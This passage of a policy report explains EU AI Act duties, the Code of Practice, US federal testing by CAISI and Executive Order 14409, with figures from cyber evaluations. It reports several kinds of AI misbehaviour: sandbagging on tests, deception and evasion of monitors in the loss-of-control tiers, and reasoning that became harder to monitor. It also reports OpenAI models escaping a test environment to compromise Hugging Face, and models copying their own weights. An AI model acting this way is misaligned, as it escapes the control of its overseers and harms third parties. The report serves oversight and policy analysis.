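If the agency needs more, for instance because the public will use the model directly, it can ask for the results of political bias tests, the system's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and any training done abroad. It can also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, so a developer that modified its model to satisfy the AI Act might have to tell an American agency about the changes.

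Under the memorandum, agencies should make compliance with these requirements a condition of payment where appropriate. An agency that does so can terminate the contract if the seller breaks the requirements and refuses to fix the problem. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Later guidance has passed the rules on to individual departments. For example, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff a letter in May on applying the two principles.

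The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* called the memorandum the federal government's most significant AI regulation so far, because the government is the world's largest buyer and its terms can change how companies design their products. That may have been fair in December 2025, but the requirements have large gaps. They don't cover models that agencies obtain under a free open-source license, and the memorandum only encourages agencies to apply them to national security systems. Many agencies buy through resellers, which can pass on only the information the developer gives them. The memorandum also expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

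The documents go to the agency, and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them. They mainly cover truthfulness and political bias, so an agency that followed the instructions exactly would learn about a model's ability to help with biological weapons only if the developer had covered it in a system card.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers object to disclosure mainly on commercial and security grounds. Choosing, cleaning and mixing data is a large part of what makes one model better than another, and a competitor could copy a published method without paying to develop it. On security, a full account of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them, and a list of the websites a developer relies on could show an attacker where to plant false or malicious text for the next model to learn from.

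The AI Act protects technical documentation fairly well. Article 53 applies the Act's confidentiality rules to everything that authorities obtain, explicitly including trade secrets. The AI Office can therefore read how a developer filtered its data or how a red team broke the safeguards without revealing this to competitors or attackers. The remaining risk of leaks grows with the number of officials who hold the files, but sending documents only on request helps to limit it. The US budget office similarly told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

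The training data summary is meant to be public, so the Commission tried to protect secrets by asking for less. Developers can withhold the proportions of their data mix, the terms of their licenses and the names of private datasets that are not publicly known. The rest is mostly information about public material. The owner of a popular website can often see visits from OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in the site's records, so confirming that OpenAI crawled the site reveals little. A complete list of sites would reveal somewhat more, because it would show competitors which ones a developer found worth using. It could also help attackers choose where to plant text, though they could already guess many of the largest sources.

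A list of domains would help copyright holders decide whom to sue, which gives companies another reason to be vague. Goodwin (2026) observed a similar pattern under California's training data law, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures seemed designed to meet the requirements without revealing details of particular datasets that could weaken trade secret protection. Apertus shows that a developer can fill in the EU template thoroughly, but it is a weak counterexample because a public research project has fewer commercial secrets to lose.

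Even a complete list of sources would not show what a developer filtered out or why, and those choices could lead two developers to train very different models from the same web pages. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such mandates do little for accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning behind AI systems stay hidden. The AI Act requires developers to record much of this, including how they selected data and why they made their main design choices. But that information is in the confidential file, so outside researchers have to rely on the AI Office to ask for it and to notice any problems.

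## What must a developer do in the EU before releasing a powerful model?

Before placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market, a developer must test it, reduce the serious risks it poses and protect it from theft. It must also report serious incidents. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and doesn't need official approval to release the model. If it follows the Code of Practice, it must explain its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release.

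### The four duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties to those that apply to all general-purpose models. The developer must:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from developing, releasing or using it
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
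4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on

The article does not list tests, define acceptable risk or set a deadline in days. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies much of this detail in ten commitments. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, independent experts appointed by the Commission led the nine-month drafting process. Following the Code is optional, as it is for the documentation duties.

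OpenAI is a useful example because it has endorsed the Code and published a good deal about applying it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) is the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. OpenAI released the summary on 28 May, about three months before GPT-6 Astra went on the EU market.

| When | What a developer following the Code must do |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission |
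| Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release | Finish its safety framework |
| Within five business days of finishing the framework | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment and decide whether to proceed |
| By the day of release | Give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim version if it qualifies for a delay |
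| After release | Monitor the model, report serious incidents and update the Model Report |

### The safety framework

The framework covers the whole company, so a developer can use the same one for several models. It describes how the company will assess risks, which levels of risk it recognizes and what safeguards it would need at each level. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached, which gives the AI Office some warning.

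At least once a year after release, the developer must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. If they haven't, the developer must record each lapse and the reason for it.

The Code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. The simplest way to comply is to have a board committee oversee risk management and put a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. This is meant to separate the person who assesses a model from the people whose success depends on releasing it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) compares these rules with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a checklist. At OpenAI, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes.

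### Identifying the risks

Every developer that follows the Code must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model could make it much easier to produce or use such weapons, or make an attack more harmful.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyberattack.** The model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
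- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes.

For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. For example, a small criminal gang might use the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write a program that exploits it. This scenario would help the developer choose tests that show whether the model can find flaws in that kind of software and how much skill the gang would still need.

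OpenAI assesses the same four risks. It defines systemic risk as a foreseeable risk of severe harm, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The Code has no comparable figures.

### Setting risk levels in advance

For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the developer decides what would count as more dangerous before it builds such a model.

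OpenAI has three tiers for each of three risks. In simplified form, they are:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gives help similar to public sources, or technical help with known methods | Lets small organizations expand their attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
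| Biological and chemical weapons | Offers little more than a search engine, or minor help to experts | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only when heavily prompted | Works at about expert level and can reliably avoid detection | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

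For the second biological and chemical tier, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what tools available in 2021 could give. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the chatbots already on sale, each release might seem to add little danger, even if the total increase since 2021 was large.

OpenAI has not published any tiers for harmful manipulation. It describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit because the success of an influence campaign depends on things a laboratory test can't easily reproduce, such as how many accounts spread a message and who sees it. But the Code lets developers replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the main four, and harmful manipulation is one of the four. OpenAI's published approach seems to fall short of this requirement, although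 the full framework it must give the AI Office may contain more.

### Evaluating the model

Developers must run quick, often automated tests during development at points they choose in advance, such as each time the computing used in training doubles. Before release, they must carry out a full assessment that includes more demanding evaluations.

The Code puts much of its emphasis on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Even with enough time and good tools, a model may refuse to help, or deliberately do badly because it has detected a test ("sandbagging"). To reduce the risk of underestimating the model, testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse it in the developer's scenarios. If the criminal gang in the example above could connect the model to professional hacking software, the testers should do the same. They should also have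 access to a version with as few safeguards as possible.

The Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Testers must also probe the model without a fixed script to look for unexpected abilities, and they must try to break its safeguards.

Refusals caused a problem of this kind in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model solved 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, failed 30 and refused the other 30. OpenAI's method would score it 70, while counting refusals as failures would score it 40. The higher score probably overstates the model's ability, but when the purpose is to detect danger, overstating ability is safer than understating it.

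OpenAI is similarly cautious with its tiers and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

### When developers need external evaluators

A developer that follows the Code must have qualified external evaluators test the model as well as its own staff, with two exceptions.

The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model" on the risk in question. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must know it well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk, and the developer must not foresee it causing harm in any materially different way. A smaller,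 weaker version of GPT-6 Astra might qualify by comparison with Astra, but a developer's most capable new model usually would not.

The second exception is for a developer that searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator. It could show that it searched by keeping a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter because testing for risks such as biological weapons takes specialized knowledge and strict security.

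An evaluator must have expertise in the risk and no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A testing company that earned most of its income from OpenAI would struggle to meet that standard. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, and discussed it in July with experts from 19 organizations. The European Commission published the office's report on the meeting, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on 21 October. The report describes the office's views as subject to change.

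Even an independent evaluator can't do much without time and good access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that external evaluators often get too little time, access and information about the model. It criticizes the Code for requiring "appropriate" access without defining it. The Code gives some guidance, such as the 20-day period and the version with few safeguards, but leaves developers to judge what each evaluation needs.

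The publication of external findings is another weak point. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that OpenAI had the final say over which external findings appeared in its system cards. Under the Code, the developer's Model Report to the AI Office must include any available reports from its external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, so the AI Office may learn more than the public does.

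The Code requires external evaluation unless one of the exceptions applies. In its public framework, OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from external experts, who could include independent evaluators.

External testing must continue after release. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

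### Protecting the model from theft

A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer must therefore decide which attackers it needs to keep out. Its defenses must at least protect against insiders and criminal groups comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The developer must also consider any other attackers it expects. For a leading company, these would presumably include foreign intelligence services.

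The Code lists measures such as encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every device that stores them and screening staff who could gain access. It also counts AI models as insiders, so developers must run them in isolated environments to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

These security rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. They also stop applying once the developer publishes the weights.

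### The decision to release

The developer then compares the results with its risk tiers, adding a safety margin for errors such as tests that missed an ability or safeguards that users later get around. It may release the model only if it judges both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold the model or restrict access, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

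OpenAI looks at the "residual risk", meaning the risk left after safeguards, so reaching a high tier does not automatically block a release. It could release a model in its highest cyberattack tier if it thought the safeguards were strong enough. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes recommendations on this.

GPT-6 Astra shows how much judgment such decisions can involve. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of deception or other misconduct. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that this monitoring had become harder and less reliable with Astra. The company released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended. OpenAI stated that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring ability. It had to judge how far to trust the model's alignment when monitoring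 had weakened, and no test result could have settled that question.

### The Model Report

The developer sets out its reasoning in the Model Report. The main part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must also include:

- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with an account of how the testers obtained and scored them
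- at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
- what access and resources the developer gave its internal and external evaluators
- how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months

The random examples can show officials why a model got its score. An official who reads five attempts at a hacking task might see that the model failed because of a broken tool, and can ask the developer for a larger sample. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

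A developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer immediately provides an interim version. That version must explain why the developer is proceeding and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

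GPT-6 Astra went on the EU market on 3 September, which was also the normal deadline. With the full delay, the deadline would have been 24 September, three weeks after the model became available.

A developer must update the report if something materially undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a large improvement in the model's abilities. If the developer makes the change deliberately, for instance through further training, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless it plans to release a stronger model in less than a month or another exception applies. OpenAI says it will skip this update if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, but the Code's exception applies only if they have not changed at all.

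The Model Report isn't public. The developer must publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive information from it. In practice, OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards.

### Reporting serious incidents

Deadlines for the first report on a serious incident depend on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
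|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying them elsewhere | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Deadlines under the European Commission's Code run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, even if the model contributed only indirectly. A reasonably likely link is enough, so the developer can't wait for proof. The deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances.

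The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach of this kind.

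### Do developers grade their own work?

Developers choose their own tiers, run many of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Martino Lena argues that this leaves the AI Office enforcing standards that the companies wrote. The Code requires developers to justify their criteria but gives them room to decide what counts as an adequate justification. It also allows them to treat judgments, such as how to count refusals, as technical details. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where such judgments arise and require every developer to explain its choice at each.

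*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the research organization GovAI, describes a similar problem with biological risks. Developers use different methods, points of comparison and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare. They are also less consistent in addressing models offered through trusted access programs, which give approved users abilities the general public doesn't get.

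The main defence of legally required self-assessment is that, unlike a voluntary promise, it makes the developer give a regulator its reasons, along with evidence that could show they were wrong. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to raise problems with developers in technical discussions first. If that fails, the Commission can demand more information, require further safeguards, impose a fine or have the model withdrawn.

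A tax return works similarly. The taxpayer calculates the tax, but the tax office can check the calculation and punish a false one. However, tax law defines income, while no EU rule defines how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Filing the reasoning with the AI Office is therefore a better safeguard against careless or dishonest assessments than against lenient standards that a company applies honestly. Officials could more easily challenge a lenient standard if they could compare it directly with those of other developers, which is a good argument for Martino Lena's list and for more uniform reporting.

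Another weakness is that the AI Office may receive the full Model Report only after the release. Officials may already know a good deal about the model by then from discussions with developers that began in 2025. If they find a serious mistake in the report, the Commission can still restrict a model that runs on the developer's own computers. But if the developer has published the weights, neither the company nor the Commission can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

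## What does the US government test before a release?

Before an American developer releases a powerful model, the federal government can test it for dangers to national security, but only if the developer agrees. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has agreements with five developers and mainly tests whether models can hack or help with biological and chemical weapons. Executive Order 14409 set up a separate process for models that are exceptionally good at hacking. CAISI has published detailed reports on Chinese models, but no comparable report on an American one.

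| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
| Who leads | CAISI, with testers from other agencies | The NSA, whose director decides which models qualify |
| When | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |
| What is public | Reports on Chinese models | The order, but not the framework for applying it |

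### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI inherited its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from the AI Safety Institute, and both continue under updated memoranda of understanding, a spokesperson told Axios. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new versions reflect instructions from the Commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The same announcement, on 5 May 2026, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It did not mention Amazon or Meta, although both had promised the White House in 2023 to test their systems before release.

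The agreements let CAISI test a model before the public can use it, test it again afterward and do related research. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total seems to include tests after release, so it doesn't show how many models CAISI examined beforehand. NIST did not name the models or give results.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. These safeguards include separate filters that block dangerous requests and training that makes the model itself refuse them. When CAISI compared American models with a Chinese one in July, it used versions without the filters but with the trained refusals, so its scores may still have understated what the American models could do.

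Testers from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials could presumably use secret information, such as details of a weapon, that they couldn't include in an ordinary test.

The center recently changed its name, and NIST's page now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most of its published work carries the old name. According to the page, the center leads only unclassified evaluations.

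### A published example: Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made its model Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model's hacking ability and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. People could already use the model, but nobody outside Moonshot could yet download it and remove its safeguards.

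One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Crashing the program earns some credit, reading and changing its memory earns more, and the highest level is running any code the attacker wants. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent but never reached the highest level.

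The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in V8 that the model used to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
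| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation was easier than many real targets because nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers deliberately left a way through. The single success is good evidence that the model can carry out a long attack without help, but these conditions make it weak evidence that the model could break into a well-run bank.

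### How CAISI compares models

CAISI also combines results from many tests into one score, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

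A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Before publishing the results, CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, and gave it 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

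DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and DeepSeek could not have trained its model on the tests that were not public. The difference is a good argument for having someone other than the developer choose the tests.

### What is public about Chinese and American models

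CAISI has published a series of reports on Chinese models, starting with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's abilities, how easily an attacker can hijack it and how well its safeguards work, with an appendix on how CAISI ran the tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack on V8.

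The GLM-5.2 report includes American models only for comparison. Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, against 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. This is some independent evidence for Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. CAISI also compared how often the Chinese and American models answered sensitive biological questions. It did not report what it had found in any American model before release, or whether the developer had fixed the problems.

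The AI Safety Institute was more open at the end of the Biden administration, when it announced a joint test with its British counterpart before a model's release. CAISI took over in 2025, and its list of publications on NIST's website includes no such report on an American model since then.

How CAISI gets access to a model probably explains part of the difference. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's consent. But it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, and a developer that expects embarrassing publicity may stop cooperating. CAISI's official tasks also include assessing foreign models and the state of international competition, which gives it a reason to publicize weaknesses in Chinese models.

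In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized Wall Street Journal reporting. At the end of the month, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued in his letter that published findings help other researchers and alert businesses to unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

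CAISI still published some reports during the pause. Its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, and by early December the center's list included one on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, which seems too broad, at least for Chinese models. The pause may have changed little for American models, since CAISI had not been publishing separate reports on them.

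### The process in Executive Order 14409

Section 3(b) of the order told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. The full text from the White House provides for three steps:

1. **Ask whether the model qualifies.** While a model is still in development, its developer can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking ability passes the classified threshold.
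2. **Give the government access.** The developer can let the government use a qualifying model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against leaks by its own staff.
3. **Help choose the partners.** The developer and the government together select the organizations that will get the model early.

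The partners are meant to use the model for defense. A power company, for example, can use a model that is good at finding flaws to identify weak points in its own systems and fix them before criminals get a similar tool. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organizations that should get help getting access to such models. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

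In the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model. Many reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead describe it as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give its model to selected banks and utilities on 1 June and to the public on 1 July, the government could get access from 2 May, 60 days before the public release.

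Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the order. The order does not specify how to count the days if a developer skips the trusted partners and releases its model directly to the public.

Section 3(b) doesn't set a standard that a model must meet before release or specify what happens if officials find a serious danger. They could warn the developer, suggest safeguards or ask for a delay. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

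That clause applies only to Section 3, so it does not ban compulsory review in general. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to federal agencies, so an agency with a separate legal power to restrict a model could still use that power.

According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft of the order set a 90-day review period. Under that draft, the government could have had the model in the example above from 3 March. A period that long would burden developers that release new models every few months. Anthropic, for instance, introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April and its successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, in June. Axios also noted reports from early May that the administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, which is one of the things Section 3(c) does not authorize.

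The new process overlaps with CAISI's work, but Section 3 doesn't name CAISI and gives its parent department, Commerce, only a consulting role. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to finish the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a White House official confirmed they had met the deadline and were discussing next steps. The White House planned to discuss the framework with companies on 4 August.

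Unlike the benchmark and the threshold, the framework is not classified, but the White House did not release it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and it appears to have remained unpublished as of early December.

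The public therefore knows the outline given in the order but not the working details. These might include which office a developer should contact, who runs the tests, what the government may do with the results and how it chooses trusted partners. A smaller developer that didn't see the draft may not know these details either.

### Arguments about secrecy

The case for keeping test tasks secret also applies to some results. A report that a model had found a new way into a common industrial control system would show attackers where to look before anyone had fixed the flaw. Developers also have a legitimate interest in hiding an unreleased product's abilities from competitors.

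Even Senator Budd, who wants CAISI to publish more, supported a role for the NSA. He cited its cybersecurity expertise and the risk of foreign governments stealing American models or tampering with their training data.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the benchmark will be classified but criticizes how much authority the order gives to the NSA. The agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and no outside experts can catch mistakes. The article also objects that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. A utility that wants early access can't tell whether it qualifies, and a company the government turns down has no published standard on which to base an appeal.

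The article proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluations. These centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The article also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does.

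Publishing the criteria seems easy to justify, because a list of qualifications would not help anyone attack a network. The research centers would be a more limited check. They could find technical errors, such as a test that consistently scored one type of model too low. But several rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the agency they were checking.

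Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with federal reviews of drugs, vehicles and environmental permits, which involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine. The comparison is a little unfair because the order's scheme is voluntary, and a company that can decline to take part needs less protection than one that must get approval. It becomes much fairer if the government puts pressure on companies that decline.

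CAISI keeps PortBench, one of its programming tests, private, but its reports include each model's score and a short description of what the test measures. The government could publish the same information for at least some hacking tests once a model is on sale. It has even less reason to withhold an unclassified document about procedure, unless the document contains details that the White House has not mentioned.

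### Releases that the government delayed or changed

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest known case of a delay. In June 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came before the framework under Executive Order 14409 was finished.

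OpenAI agreed on 26 June to release its most powerful model in stages, and customers needed government clearance to use it (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). About 20 organizations got access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary and did not want government-controlled access to become normal.

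The White House dropped its objections in early July, after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI then scheduled the general release for 9 July. The limited release had lasted about two weeks. It isn't clear which agency did the testing, what it found or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. The tests may have revealed a problem, or officials may only have wanted time to run them.

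According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying OpenAI didn't need one. That matches the order, which created no permit requirement. But OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, because the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the new reviews "nominally voluntary", which seems accurate in this case.

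In June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic thought Fable 5's extra safeguards against misuse made it safe enough, but officials disagreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic had no way to enforce this, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

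Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days. The government had imposed this compulsory restriction under a separate legal power, and Section 3(c) did not prevent it. No public evidence links the restriction to a test that CAISI or the NSA ran before the release.

Testing has also led to less dramatic changes. According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts in 2025 of security improvements they had made after CAISI and its British counterpart examined their systems. The companies chose to disclose these improvements. If a developer fixed a problem without disclosing it, the public would probably never know that testing had led to the fix.

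## What holds companies to voluntary commitments?

The EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord are both voluntary, but the consequences of ignoring them differ. A developer that rejects the Code still has to meet the AI Act's requirements, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. No statute penalizes a company for breaking the accord, so the pressure to keep it comes from customers, investors, courts and politicians. Judging by earlier pledges, such pressure works only in part.

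### The Code of Practice and the law behind it

The Code describes one way to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the law, and breaking it is not automatically an offense. If a signatory released a powerful model without the external testing that the Code calls for, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its legal duty to assess the model's risks before it could impose a fine. But the company would struggle to argue that its own tests were enough after promising external ones.

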